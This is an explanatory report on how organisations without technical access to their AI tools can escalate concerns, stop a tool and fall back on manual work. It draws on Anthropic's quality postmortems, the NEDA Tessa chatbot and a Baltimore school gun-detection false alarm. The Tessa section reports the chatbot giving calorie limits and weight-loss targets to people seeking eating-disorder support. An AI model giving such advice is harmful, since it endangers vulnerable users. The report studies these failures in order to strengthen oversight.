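# Escalation, stopping and manual fallback in organisations that cannot audit their AI tools

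## What an organisation can check without technical access

Escalation, stopping and manual fallback protect organisations that use artificial intelligence (AI) in their daily work. Escalation means reporting a concern about an AI tool's output to somebody who can act on it. Stopping takes the tool out of use, and manual fallback keeps the service running in the meantime. A technology company can also inspect its AI system to find the fault. A charity, school, shop or small public office usually cannot, so it relies much more on these safeguards.

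The deployer is the organisation that uses a tool in its own work, and the supplier is the company that builds, sells or runs it (the EU AI Act, the European Union's law on AI, calls the developer the "provider"). A deployer that cannot technically audit its tool has no access to the model (the trained program that produces the outputs), the training data or the code, and has no staff who could read them if the supplier handed them over. It can only enter inputs and see the outputs. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, a perspective paper on overlooked failures of AI in ordinary use, warn that such "black-box" access may be too little for a rigorous audit. The supplier often runs the tool on its own computers and can change it there.

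The example here is an invented housing charity with 40 staff, which receives 200 repair requests a day from tenants. A tool it bought from a supplier sorts each request into urgent or routine, and nobody at the charity can see how it does this.

### Running normally and wrong

Silent degradation occurs when a tool's outputs become less correct while it keeps running normally. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026), a framework paper on financial firms in the United Kingdom, gives the example of a lender that moves into a new group of customers. The lender's model still scores every application on time and every availability gauge stays green, but its decisions fit the new customers less and less well. Shelby calls the result "continuously available and continuously wrong". Staff notice an outage because the answers stop arriving, but if the charity's tool began to class gas leaks as routine,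 the charity would still get its 200 answers a day.

In Shelby's example the inputs changed. The supplier can also change the tool, and Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, has published two accounts of such changes going wrong. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs in the systems that serve its models. The first, on 5 August 2025, sent about 0.8% of the requests for one model to the wrong servers, which gave worse answers. A routine change on 29 August made the fault more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests. Anthropic's own evaluations missed the decline, and it investigated because of user reports. At the housing charity, a fault affecting the same share of requests would affect one or two of the day's 200 at first, and 32 a day at the worst hour's rate.

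The other account, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, concerns a programming assistant that got worse in March and April 2026 after three changes that the company had meant as improvements:

- On 4 March it lowered the default amount of reasoning, to shorten delays.
- On 26 March it began to clear old reasoning from idle sessions, and a bug repeated the clearing at every turn, so that the assistant seemed forgetful.
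- On 16 April it added an instruction to keep answers short, which hurt the quality of the code.

The faulty change of 26 March got past human and automated code reviews and several layers of tests, and Anthropic then needed more than a week to confirm the cause. Both accounts come from the supplier and concern general assistants, so they give no failure rate for a tool that sorts repair requests. They do suggest that a housing charity should not try to diagnose faults, since engineers with full access to the code took that long to find one. The charity has to notice when the outputs get worse and decide what to do about it.

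Shelby advises deciding in advance how much error counts as failure, even if the service is still running. He concedes that monitoring for this is considerably harder when a firm uses the model through someone else's interface and the version may change without notice. The firm then has to rely on what it can observe on its own side.

### The signals that remain

| Signal | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
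|---|---|---|
| Outputs compared with the source material | Errors that nobody has complained about; an error rate, if staff pick the outputs at random (a checked sample) | The cause; rare errors, when the sample is small |
| Complaints | Harm that staff did not see; kinds of error that nobody expected | How common the error is; errors that the affected person cannot recognise |
| Staff corrections | The errors that staff recognise | The errors that staff accept |
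| Volume of alerts or refusals | A sudden change in the tool or in what goes into it | Whether any single output is right |
| Later outcomes | Whether a decision held up in practice | Anything early enough to prevent the first harm |
| Supplier notices | Changes and faults that the supplier knows of and discloses | Faults it has not found; the effect on this deployer's work |

Comparing outputs with their source is the most useful of these checks because it doesn't depend on someone being harmed or becoming suspicious first. At the charity, a member of staff reads the tenant's message and judges whether "routine" was right. This takes time, and catching rarer errors requires a larger sample. The check also fails when the source has too little detail. If a tenant writes only that the boiler is making a noise, no reader can be sure how urgent the repair is.

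A lack of complaints from tenants is weak evidence that the tool works. In August 2025, Anthropic found early complaints about its models hard to tell from the normal variation in feedback, even though they came from people who used the models all day. Later reports contradicted one another because users whose requests had gone to a faulty server tended to be sent there again, while others saw nothing wrong. Tenants are less able to spot a fault than those users were. They never see the label on their request, only that nobody has come, and they may put that down to a busy week.

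An organisation can easily monitor the number of requests marked urgent. If it halves in a week, someone should ask why, though the cause could be mild weather rather than a change to the tool. The number can also stay steady while the tool marks the wrong requests as urgent. Later outcomes reveal missed urgent requests more readily than false alarms. If the tool classes a leak as routine, the error comes to light when the ceiling falls in, but if it classes a dripping tap as urgent, the result is one unnecessary visit, which probably nobody records as an error.

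Supplier notices are worth reading, but they can arrive long after a problem starts. Anthropic explained the change of 4 March 2026 in a message inside the product. It could not have announced the bug of 26 March at the time, because it had not yet found it. During the earlier problems, Anthropic reported on 12 September, in the status page entry *Model output quality* (2025), that it had identified the root causes. This was 38 days after the first bug.

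All of these signals are less useful when they are kept in different places. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework for human oversight, that monitoring suffers when cues are hidden, delayed or scattered across systems. At the charity, complaints would reach the front desk, corrections would stay inside the tool and news of burst pipes would go to the repair contractor, so one person needs to see all three.

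### Why a human check may catch little

Having a person review the outputs is the usual safeguard against an unreliable tool, but automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes this review less effective. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes research in aviation and task monitoring showing that people act on wrong advice and overlook problems that the system fails to flag.

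Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, tested the first form on people whose work resembles the charity's. They recruited 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles and gave each one 45 multiple-choice questions about the rules for food assistance. They randomly assigned 31 caseworkers to answer alone and 94 to see a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The chatbot was simulated, and the researchers chose in advance which suggestions would be wrong. This let them vary its accuracy from 53% to 100% and compare answers to the same question with a correct suggestion, a wrong one or none.

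Caseworkers on their own got 49% of the questions right. Thirty-five questions, harder than average, appeared with a wrong suggestion for at least some participants. Unaided accuracy on these was 38%, and a wrong suggestion lowered it by about 18 percentage points. The drop was largest on easy questions, where accuracy fell from 75% to about 30%. Only four of the 35 questions were easy, so the exact size of that drop is uncertain, but caseworkers gave up answers they would probably have got right by themselves. They also could not tell a good chatbot from a bad one. The correlation between the accuracy they perceived and the accuracy they had seen was 0.04, which means there was almost no relation.

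The same experiment gives a strong reason to keep such a tool. Suggestions raised accuracy by 21 points on average, and even the worst chatbots, which were right 53% to 73% of the time, raised it by 8 points. Caseworkers also ignored much of the correct advice, and even with a flawless chatbot they answered only 65% of the hard questions correctly. *What is Human in Judgment* (2026) compared people at the United States Military Academy with the general public at identifying aircraft, and both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. That experiment did not measure another form of automation bias, overlooking problems that the machine misses, which is more dangerous for the housing charity. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, automation bias occurred in about 7% of cases. Time pressure did not make it more frequent, though it may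 have made it more severe.

The pathologists were reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their own first assessment. This suggests that having the checker sort each request before seeing the tool's label could be a simple precaution when checking a sample. In a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work. If changing "routine" to "urgent" means filling in a form, the charity should expect fewer changes.

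Human checking can still be useful, but its value depends on the checker's circumstances. Where those are bad enough, the result is nominal human oversight, a review that exists on paper but has little power to change anything. Kasneci and Kasneci call this "fictional human oversight". *The Mitigating ‘Hidden’ AI Risks Toolkit* (2025), a guide from Government Communications, the British government's communications service, gives an invented example in which a hiring manager must check an AI tool's scores for job applicants. She reads each score and the tool's short rationale, finds both plausible and changes nothing.

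Suppose the housing charity asks one employee to approve all 200 labels in an hour. She has 18 seconds for each request, about half the time the Los Angeles caseworkers typically spent on a question. If she sees only the label and a one-line summary, she has no evidence to check the label against. And if she needs her manager's consent to change a label, she can't act on a correct suspicion until the manager is free. Gaube and colleagues also distinguish noticing a problem from acting on it. Monitoring requires that the information is available and that the overseer detects it and interprets it correctly, while intervening requires authority, skill and an action that is feasible at that moment. They use the term "illusion of control" for what an overseer provides when she has the responsibility but not the means.

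A low number of corrections may mean that the tool is good or that reviewers are approving outputs without really checking them, as Kasneci and Kasneci observe. They propose measuring the average review time, how often reviewers override or escalate, and the share of deliberately planted errors that reviewers catch. The charity could plant errors without the supplier's help by adding a few mislabelled requests to the pile and counting how many of them the reviewers flag.

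### From a concern to a restart

Suppose a repairs assistant at the charity notices on a Friday afternoon that three messages about a smell of gas are in the routine queue. She can move those three herself, but whether anyone checks for others depends on arrangements the charity has already made.

Her concern needs an *escalation pathway*, a fixed route, with names and time limits, by which a concern about an output reaches a person who can act on it. An instruction to tell a manager is not enough if the manager is away. The person at the end of the route needs *stop authority*, the right to switch the tool off without asking anyone else. Otherwise, they can only pass the concern on while the tool keeps sorting requests. A *stop rule* is a condition, written down before use, that requires the deployer to switch the tool off when the condition is met. The charity's condition might be a single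 gas leak in the routine queue. With this rule, the person with stop authority doesn't have to argue about whether three errors among several hundred requests are a lot. The rule works only if somebody watches for the condition, using the signals described above.

When the tool is switched off, somebody still has to sort 200 requests a day. A *manual fallback* is the staffed and practised way of delivering the service without the tool. According to Shelby, a fallback that a firm has documented but not resourced is not a control, and the human path counts only while people have the skill to run it and practise it often enough. Lacking a fallback also weakens the earlier controls, because a manager who knows that nobody can sort the requests by hand will hesitate to use her authority and will find reasons why the rule does not apply.

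The last term is the *restart condition*, which states what somebody must show, and to whom, before the deployer uses a stopped tool again. A deployer that cannot audit the tool has no direct way to verify the supplier's claim to have fixed the problem, but it can ask for a fresh checked sample and for correct results on the messages the tool got wrong. If nobody has set the condition beforehand, the deployer will probably choose the restart date under pressure from the growing backlog.

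### When switching off does harm

A *fail-safe* is an arrangement that leaves the service in the least harmful state available when something fails. Two hypothetical firms in Shelby illustrate why that state is not always "off".

In one example, a financial firm uses an AI assistant to answer customers' first questions and keeps a staffed contact centre that can handle the full volume. If the assistant starts to give wrong answers, the firm can turn it off and have staff take the calls. Waiting times may grow, but customers will no longer get wrong answers from the assistant. The firm may be tempted to cut the contact centre, but this fallback works only while the centre can still handle the volume.

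The other firm replaced its fixed payment-monitoring rules with a machine-learning model and has since scrapped the rules. If the model is faulty, the firm can turn it off, but must then either let payments through unmonitored or hold them all up. If the firm leaves it on, the model may miss payments it should catch. Shelby suggests maintaining a set of fallback rules or planning an exit, either of which the firm would have to do in the months before a failure.

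An organisation can sometimes stop using a tool for some tasks and keep it for others. In a hospital example from Gaube and colleagues, a radiologist overrides a single wrong output, while the clinical lead suspends the tool only for the conditions where it has gone wrong and reports the fault to the vendor. The housing charity could likewise have staff sort every message that mentions gas, water or electricity and leave the rest to the tool. If the charity switches the tool off altogether and the software files unsorted requests as routine by default, reports of gas leaks would be even more likely to be missed than they were with the fault. A fail-safe setup would send unsorted requests to a queue that a person reads the same day.

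## An eating disorder charity's chatbot: a concern that arrived from outside

On 30 May 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity, took down a chatbot called Tessa after a warning from a member of the public. Tessa had given weight-loss advice on a website for people with eating disorders. NEDA deployed the chatbot, researchers at several universities had written its programme, and a company called Cass (formerly X2AI) ran the software free of charge.

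### A scripted programme and a closing helpline

Tessa delivered Body Positive, a course meant to prevent eating disorders in at-risk women aged 18 to 30. Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues (2022) describe how they built the chatbot in *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders*. After an introduction, each user worked through eight conversations on subjects such as exercise, bingeing and images in the media. The researchers wrote the replies in advance, and an algorithm classified each user message as positive, negative or unsure to select a fitting reply.

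Scripted replies can still do harm when they follow the wrong message. When Tessa asked one user for a small healthy eating goal, the user typed "Don't eat", and the chatbot congratulated her on her hard work. The researchers found such faults by reading transcripts every month. Seven of them reviewed more than 150,000 messages over six months, in at most 60 hours in total. They recommended continuing these reviews even after the program was final, because any later change could introduce new faults.

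NEDA put Tessa on its website in February 2022. It also ran a helpline, which nearly 70,000 people used that year, according to WHYY's *National Eating Disorders Association phases out human helpline, pivots to chatbot*. A handful of paid staff and between 90 and 165 volunteers answered the calls and messages. They could not respond immediately to 46% of first contacts, and a reply to a message could take 6 to 11 days. On 31 March 2023, four days after the staff formally notified NEDA that they had voted to unionise, NEDA told them it would close the helpline. NEDA denied that the two were connected and cited the waiting times and its legal liability for callers in crisis.

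### Maxwell's screenshots

News of the closure led Sharon Maxwell, a consultant in San Diego who had struggled with an eating disorder for years, to try the chatbot in late May. She asked how it supported people with eating disorders, and it soon advised her to lose 1 to 2 pounds a week, eat no more than 2,000 calories a day and run a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories, according to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023). The Wall Street Journal's *A Chatbot Was Designed to Help Prevent Eating Disorders* (2023) reports that it also recommended daily weigh-ins. Doctors consider losing 1 to 2 pounds a week generally safe for people who need to lose weight for their health, but not for someone with anorexia. A reviewer who checked only whether the advice was medically sound might have approved it.

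Maxwell described the exchange on Instagram. *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot* (Morris, 2023) reports her account that NEDA officials first posted that her claims were a lie, then deleted the post after she sent them screenshots. Alexis Conason, a psychologist who treats eating disorders, also tried Tessa and got the same weight-loss target. Less than 24 hours after receiving Maxwell's screenshots, NEDA announced that it had taken the chatbot down.

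NEDA took the chatbot, Tessa, offline before it knew the cause of the problem, and its first explanation was probably wrong. It told Cheddar, a news network, in a statement that somebody had hacked the chatbot. By 9 June Michiel Rauws, the chief executive of Cass, had told reporters that his company had given Tessa the ability to write new replies. If NEDA had waited for a diagnosis, the chatbot would have stayed online for several more days.

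### From fixed replies to generated ones

In 2022 Cass added a question-and-answer feature based on generative AI, which composes new sentences instead of choosing from a list. The Wall Street Journal's *How a Chatbot Went Rogue* (2023) reports that the company rolled this out to its chatbots, including Tessa. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said that nobody had told the charity and that it would not have approved the change. Rauws called the change a "systems upgrade" and said that NEDA's contract covered it.

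Both could be right, since a contract can allow upgrades without requiring the supplier to announce each one (a clause requiring notice of changes can close this gap). But NEDA also told Cheddar that its arrangement with Cass left "zero opportunity for generative programming", so the two sides seem to have disagreed about the terms as well as the notice.

Cass also defended the feature itself. Rauws said that it drew only on authoritative sources, that its answers carried disclaimers and that the company could fix a flaw within an hour of a user pointing it out. In the weight-loss conversation, the chatbot had recommended consulting a healthcare provider. These precautions mainly protect against false information. Maxwell complained that ordinary dieting advice is dangerous for a particular group of readers, which a disclaimer doesn't change.

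The commentary *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* argues that Tessa was never truly rule-based, because it contained a proprietary AI algorithm from the beginning. Chan and colleagues themselves called it a hybrid. But the algorithm was meant to select suitable replies from a script, which a person could read before any user did. Once the chatbot could write its own replies, nobody could read every possible reply in advance.

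The upgrade also left NEDA without evidence for the tool it was offering. *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2021) reports a trial in which researchers randomly assigned 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder to the chatbot or a waiting list and followed them for six months. Concerns about weight and shape fell further in the chatbot group, though the difference was small, about a fifth of a standard deviation. The chatbot group's odds of remaining free of a clinical eating disorder at six months were 2.1 times those of the waiting-list group (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 3.6). Depression and anxiety changed no more with the chatbot than without it.

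These results come from the scripted version. The eight conversations may have kept helping people after the upgrade, but no woman in the trial had received a generated answer, so the trial could not show whether such answers were safe. Researchers can test a generative chatbot in the same way. Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot reduced depression, anxiety, and eating disorder risk symptoms*, summarises a trial in which users of a generative chatbot improved more than people on a waiting list. That result would not apply to a different generative chatbot, or to a substantially altered version of the same one.

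### Two earlier warnings

Maxwell was not the first person to notice something wrong. Michigan Public traced two earlier incidents:

| When | Who noticed | What Tessa wrote | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Monika Ostroff, head of another eating disorders charity | Advice to eat "healthy" snacks such as fruit instead of chips | NEDA passed on her screenshots, and the wording soon disappeared |
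| Early 2023 | Not made public | An answer outside NEDA's guidelines | Rauws says NEDA alerted Cass, which dealt with it at once; Thompson did not know which incident he meant |
| Late May 2023 | Sharon Maxwell | Calorie limits and a weight-loss target | NEDA took the chatbot down |

So NEDA did have a way to raise problems with Cass, and it worked quickly, but in October the process ended once the offending text was removed. People still disagree about where that text came from. Rauws said it was part of the script, while Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, the psychologist who helped lead the research team, denied her team had written it. Either way, Tessa was sending users a reply that its designers did not recognise. Asking how it had got there might have revealed the upgrade months before Maxwell's test.

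Ostroff, Maxwell and Conason worked in the field and knew at once what was wrong with the replies. A user who was already restricting her food might have welcomed a calorie target and seen no reason to complain. For this kind of error, informed outsiders are a better source of warnings than the people at risk, and a deployer should make it easy for those outsiders to get in touch.

Maxwell complained publicly on Instagram, and by her account NEDA first denied the complaint. The screenshots changed that because they preserved the chatbot's exact words, and Conason's test made it harder to dismiss the exchange as a one-off. Cass controlled the software, but NEDA could then remove Tessa from its own website without access to it. News reports attribute the decision to NEDA and do not identify anyone with the authority to stop the chatbot.

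The charity could have created a usable channel by putting a contact address beside the chat window, asking for a screenshot and naming someone who had to try the same question the same day. That person should not be the one who handles the charity's publicity, because they have a reason to defend it. The housing charity could do something similar by text message. If each tenant's acknowledgement stated whether the request was urgent or routine and gave a number to call if that looked wrong, tenants could report errors they cannot see now.

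### What 5,289 users can show

In an email to VentureBeat, Thompson wrote that 5,289 people had used Tessa and "we hadn't seen anything like that". The figure is reassuring if every harmful reply would have led to a complaint and there were no complaints. Under those assumptions, the statistical rule of three puts the highest plausible proportion of users affected, with 95% confidence, at about 3 divided by the number of users. That is 3 / 5,289, or roughly one user in 1,760.

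The calculation depends heavily on how many affected users complain. If only one in 100 did, the limit would be a hundred times higher, at 5.7%, and about 300 people could have received harmful advice without anyone complaining. Nobody knows the real proportion. Some of the 5,289 also used Tessa before the upgrade, and their experience has no bearing on generated replies. Ostroff's complaint, though about milder advice, means the record was not entirely free of complaints.

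NEDA also had a figure based on messages. Traffic rose by 600% around the holiday weekend, which Thompson attributed partly to "bad actors" trying to trick the chatbot, and Cass judged about 25 of 25,000 messages, or one in 1,000, to be unhealthy. In the study by Chan and colleagues, each user exchanged about 65 messages with the chatbot on average. If one in 1,000 messages were harmful and these were spread evenly, about 6% of such users would see at least one. Harmful replies probably cluster in conversations about food and weight, so fewer people would be affected, but those who ask about dieting would see more of them. Many people were testing Tessa that weekend, so the rate for ordinary users could have been higher or lower.

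### Test conversations by staff

NEDA could have checked what its chatbot was writing without waiting for a complaint. Maxwell found the fault in 35 minutes by typing questions, and any member of staff could have done the same. NEDA mentioned no regular tests of this kind in its statements to the press. Faith Fischetti, one of its helpline volunteers, tried Tessa on her own initiative after the closure notice. She said in a Michigan Radio story, republished by WHYY, that it gave her links unrelated to her questions. She and her colleagues would have made good testers because they knew what people with eating disorders ask.

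If a chatbot is scripted, staff can also use test conversations to detect changes the supplier has not announced. They keep the approved list of replies and ask the chatbot the same questions every week. Any sentence that is not on the list, even a harmless one, means somebody has altered the system. Staff can make this comparison without knowing anything about generative AI.

A generative chatbot may answer the same question differently each time, so staff have to repeat the important questions and judge every answer. The choice of questions matters more than their number. At the weekend's average rate of one harmful reply in 1,000, ten messages would have about a 1% chance of producing one. If a pointed question about losing weight produced a harmful reply one time in five (an assumed rate), asking it ten times would have an 89% chance of producing at least one. Staff also have to ask follow-up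 questions, because Maxwell's first answer contained only a hint of what came next.

The housing charity's equivalent is a set of ten invented repair requests, each with a label that staff have agreed on. An employee submits them every Monday, marked as tests so that nobody arranges a repair. If the tool labelled a message about a smell of gas urgent last week and labels it routine today, something has probably changed, and she reports it without waiting for a tenant to complain. The check takes a few minutes. A fixed set will miss faults in subjects it leaves out, so the charity should add a message whenever a complaint reveals a new kind of error.

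### No human service to return to

When NEDA removed Tessa, it had already shut or was about to shut the helpline. Thompson said that offering Tessa and closing the helpline were separate decisions, which reporters had conflated. She said the board had reviewed the helpline for three years and NEDA had never meant a chatbot to provide the same human connection. The dates partly support her, as Tessa had been on the website for more than a year before the closure notice. But on 31 March the board's chair told staff to expect a "transition to Tessa" around 1 June, and a NEDA email to volunteers that day described a "pivot" towards it.

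Whichever account is right, users lost both services within weeks. Tessa offered a course and the helpline offered a person to talk to, so neither could fully replace the other. The helpline was also too overstretched to be a good manual fallback. But its people could answer questions about eating disorders, and an organisation that dismisses them cannot quickly regain their skills. Asked what direct help would remain, Thompson told the magazine WIRED about a new website, in-person events and referrals to Crisis Text Line, a separate nonprofit (*An Eating Disorder Chatbot Is Suspended for Giving Harmful Advice*, 2023).

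NEDA set a condition for restarting Tessa. The charity and the original researchers first had to revalidate all of its content. More than three years later, the menu on NEDA's home page (last updated on 2 October 2026) lists neither a chatbot nor a helpline. The charity offers a free screening test, a directory of treatment providers and guidance for friends and relatives. For people who want to speak to somebody, a 2025 version of NEDA's *Get Help* page gives the numbers of three helplines run by partner organisations, two of them open only on weekdays.

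## A school gun-detection alert: a cancellation that did not reach the principal

On the evening of 20 October 2025, police officers with drawn guns handcuffed Taki Allen, a 16-year-old who had been eating crisps outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. Gun-detection software had raised an alert about him. Trained reviewers had recognised the mistake and cancelled the alert 17 minutes before the first officer arrived, but the principal had her own copy and reported it separately.

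The software, Gun Detect, is made by the Virginia company Omnilert and searches footage from a school's existing security cameras for objects that look like firearms. Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilert?*, reports that Baltimore County Public Schools introduced it in 2023 and had installed it in all 165 schools by spring 2024.

### From the alert to the police

Allen was waiting with three friends for a lift home from football practice. According to a lawsuit the four filed in November 2026, the software put the probability of a firearm at 90%. Omnilert's monitoring staff looked at the image and passed the alert on.

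Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the official times. The alert went out at 7:04 pm. By 7:06 two of the district's safety officials and a police liaison officer had reviewed and cancelled it. At 7:17 the principal reported the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school. Because it was after school hours, the officer called the local precinct. The first officer arrived at 7:23, responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon".

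The students say that at least six police cars came and that officers made all four of them kneel, handcuffed them and searched them. No court has ruled on their allegations. WMAR-2 News' *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert* describes police video in which officers look at the alert picture after the search, and several decide that it looks more like a bag than a gun. The police department called the response appropriate "based on the information provided at the time".

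But the department already had better information, because the liaison officer who helped to cancel the alert was one of its own sergeants, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*. That information apparently never reached the officers in the cars.

### Copies "for awareness"

The district had planned only one route from an alert to the police:

| Stage | Planned route | 20 October 2025 |
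|---|---|---|
| Camera | The software flags a possible gun | It flagged the object in Allen's hand |
| Supplier's check | Omnilert's staff discard false alarms and forward the rest | They forwarded the alert |
| District's check | Trained reviewers validate or cancel the alert | Three reviewers cancelled it in about two minutes |
| Call to the police | The district's safety department reports validated alerts | The principal told the school's officer, who called the precinct |
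| Other recipients | They receive alerts and cancellations for information only | The principal read the alert and missed the cancellation |

The Maryland Office of the Inspector General for Education, a state watchdog, investigated after receiving several complaints, and The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, reports the findings. Fifteen people received the Kenwood alert, five from the school system and ten from the police. Three people made the decision, so about a dozen had a picture of a possible gunman but nothing they were asked to do. The district says it sends these copies "for awareness purposes". A principal who gets one is responsible for the students and knows a police officer she can ring, so she may well treat the picture as a call to act. When an organisation sends an alarm without instructions, some recipients will decide for themselves what to do.

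The principal opened the alert from a text message, followed the link to the video, paused it and enlarged the image. The inspector found that zooming in on a phone "could cause the user to overlook the cancellation text message". The principal said she noticed the cancellation only after she had watched the video, tried to contact safety staff and spoken to the police, who by then had cleared the school grounds. Omnilert says everyone who received the alert was notified of the cancellation. Both accounts can be true, because the cancellation could have reached her phone before she noticed it.

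Lon Engel, a lawyer for the students, disputes this version. In WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips*, he says that the principal overrode the cancellation and asks whether she had the authority to do so. The inspector's findings support the view that she missed the message, in which case the district needs to make cancellations harder to miss. It should also have a rule about whom a principal may call if she reads a cancellation and disagrees with it, since that will happen sooner or later.

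That principal might be right, because reviewers can cancel an alert about a real gun, and someone who knows the building may see what they missed. She should take her doubts to the reviewers, who can reopen the alert. If she sees a gun or hears shots herself, she should call the police at once, because she then has evidence the reviewers didn't have.

The alert may also have come to sound more certain as it passed from person to person. UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*, which summarises reporting by Ars Technica, states that the principal wrote that the object "might not" be a weapon. If so, her doubt had disappeared by the time officers set out to find a person with a weapon. According to the students' lawsuit, the responding officers also had the picture but did not look at it before drawing their guns.

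### How often an alert needed the police

Staff have received thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% required a call to the police. Matthews adds that Omnilert's monitoring had already filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged. At these rates, about 400 of every 10,000 flagged objects would reach the district, and fewer than four would require a call to the police.

The students' lawsuit presents this as more than 99% false positives, meaning alerts about something that was not a gun. Matthews points out that some alerts involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look, so the figures do not show that the software was wrong that often. They do show that a 90% score is a poor guide to whether to send armed officers. The 1% covers alerts with all scores, so high-scoring alerts may have a better record. The district could check this without the supplier's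 help by dividing the number of high-scoring alerts that needed the police by the total number of high-scoring alerts.

Engel claims the county has 12 false positives a day. If that is true and they are spread evenly over 165 schools, each school has one about every two weeks. With less than 1% of alerts needing the police, a principal would wait an average of nearly four years or longer for one that does. Almost every alert she sees will end in a cancellation, so the district should design the cancellation message as carefully as the alarm.

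Fewer alerts would mean fewer mistakes of this kind, but the software can also miss guns. In January 2025 a 17-year-old shot and killed a fellow student at Antioch High School in Nashville, which also used Omnilert. A student injured there has sued the company, alleging that the software was running and did not detect the handgun before he fired. The court has not established this, but it explains why Omnilert sends anything that could be a firearm to people for review. A stricter threshold would exchange some false alarms for some missed guns. A better cancellation costs nothing in missed guns. (A sudden rise in alerts can be a reason to stop a tool altogether, as a later case about hospital sepsis alerts illustrates.)

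The district and the inspector also disagree about how many cameras the software covers. The district counts over 7,000 and the inspector 9,500. They may have counted at different times or included different cameras. The district needs one reliable list of the cameras covered, because staff may otherwise assume that the software covers a corridor when it doesn't.

### Whether the system worked as intended

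Three days after the incident, Superintendent Myriam Rogers said the program "did what it was supposed to do". Government Technology's *AI Monitoring Mistake at Baltimore Schools Sparks Controversy* reports that she rejected the idea of a comprehensive evaluation and suggested that her staff already reviewed the system regularly. Omnilert told CBS News that the system had "operated as designed" (*A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*).

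This is a fair defence of the software and the reviewers. A detector that refers doubtful objects to people will raise false alarms, and people caught this one quickly. But the district had also set the software to notify administrators and police, so sending the alert to the principal was part of the design too. The inspector found that the district's procedures allowed cancelled alerts to reach the police as possible active threats. According to WMAR-2 News's report on the same investigation, the district loses control over what happens next once the police are involved.

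A deployer can correct these faults without access to the model. The district is responsible for the list of recipients, the instructions they get and the numbers they call, whatever the software does. Omnilert's position has also become stricter. In November 2026 it apologised to the students and stated that "a canceled alert must stay canceled".

### The family's and the council's objections

Allen and his three friends are Black. Some of the complaints to the inspector alleged that the software flags disadvantaged students and students of colour more than others. The inspector found no bias, reasoning that the software analyses a moving object and not a person's race or gender. It had reacted to the movement, position and angle of Allen's hand, and to light reflecting off what he held. Allen saw the image that evening and said the object looked like a bag of crisps.

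His grandfather, Lamont Davis, still believes that race played a part. He particularly distrusts the technology with dark-skinned people, and he doubts that the principal would have alerted anyone if the boys had been white. The inspector's reasoning doesn't fully address the first concern. Software that uses no information about race could still make more mistakes with some students than with others, for example if dark hands and dark objects are harder to tell apart in poor light. To test this, the district would have to compare false alerts across groups of students. Examining the software can't settle Davis's doubt about the principal, because it concerns a human decision. If the district logged every alert and who reported it to whom, it could at least check whether staff treat similar alerts alike.

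Two county councillors, Julian Jones and Izzy Patoka, called for a review. Jones, a former fire chief, told The Banner that when something really bad happens there are "multiple failure points". A week later he commended the district and the police for reviewing the case with him, and said they had shown him examples of the software helping to prevent bad outcomes. Their joint statement does not describe these examples, so outsiders cannot weigh them against the false alarms. Parker and Pryce of The Baltimore Sun report that in neighbouring Baltimore City, which uses a different supplier, Councilman Mark Conway proposed oversight hearings.

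### Training, recipients and the app

District officials told the inspector that they had trained principals and other administrators in person before switching the software on. They produced no attendance logs, so the inspector could not verify this. A signed list for each session would have taken little effort and let the inspector verify whether the training took place.

The inspector made three recommendations:

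- The district's safety office should review how many people receive alerts.
- Staff should open alerts in Omnilert's app, where everyone sees them in the same format, instead of relying on text messages.
- Executive staff and the county police should train together on alerts twice a year.

The district agreed to adopt them. It retrained all administrators and its police partners in November 2025 and added reminders to its annual safety training. Administrators with a concern about an alert must now contact the executive director of school safety or the executive director of schools. The police department promised to remind school officers of their after-hours procedures.

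Most of these changes rely on people who are looking at a picture of a suspected gun to remember what they learned, perhaps months earlier. Reducing the number of recipients helps even when people forget. Suppose each recipient has a 1% chance of overlooking a cancellation, independently of the others. The chance that at least one still believes the alert is then 14% with 15 recipients and 3% with three.

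Police responded to at least one more false alarm in the district soon afterwards. Hoodline (2025), a local news site citing WBAL-TV, reports that staff at Parkville High School moved students while officers investigated an Omnilert alert near 5 pm, before giving the all-clear. The report does not make clear whether anyone had cancelled the alert, so the incident may have been a different kind of failure or simply a cautious response.

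On 17 November 2026 the four Kenwood students sued Omnilert, the school board, the county and several officials and police officers. Griffith (2026), in *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips*, quotes their claim that the district had "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts". That overstates the problem, since the reviewers had a protocol and followed it, but the district lacked an effective safeguard against someone else acting on an alert the reviewers had cancelled. The students want damages and a court order barring the district from using the software until it has adequate verification procedures and training. Such an order would set a condition for restarting the software, which the district never did.

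### Rules for a single alert

Each alert needs one decision-maker, with a named deputy, and only that person's decision should lead to a call to the police. Several people can advise, as they did at Kenwood. Requiring two people to agree, a safeguard discussed later for facial recognition in shops, would have changed nothing here because the reviewers were already right. The other recipients should get the alert after the decision, or not at all. However, staff in the building may need the alert sooner so they can lock doors if the gun is real. A compromise is to hold their copies for two minutes and release them automatically if nobody has decided by then.

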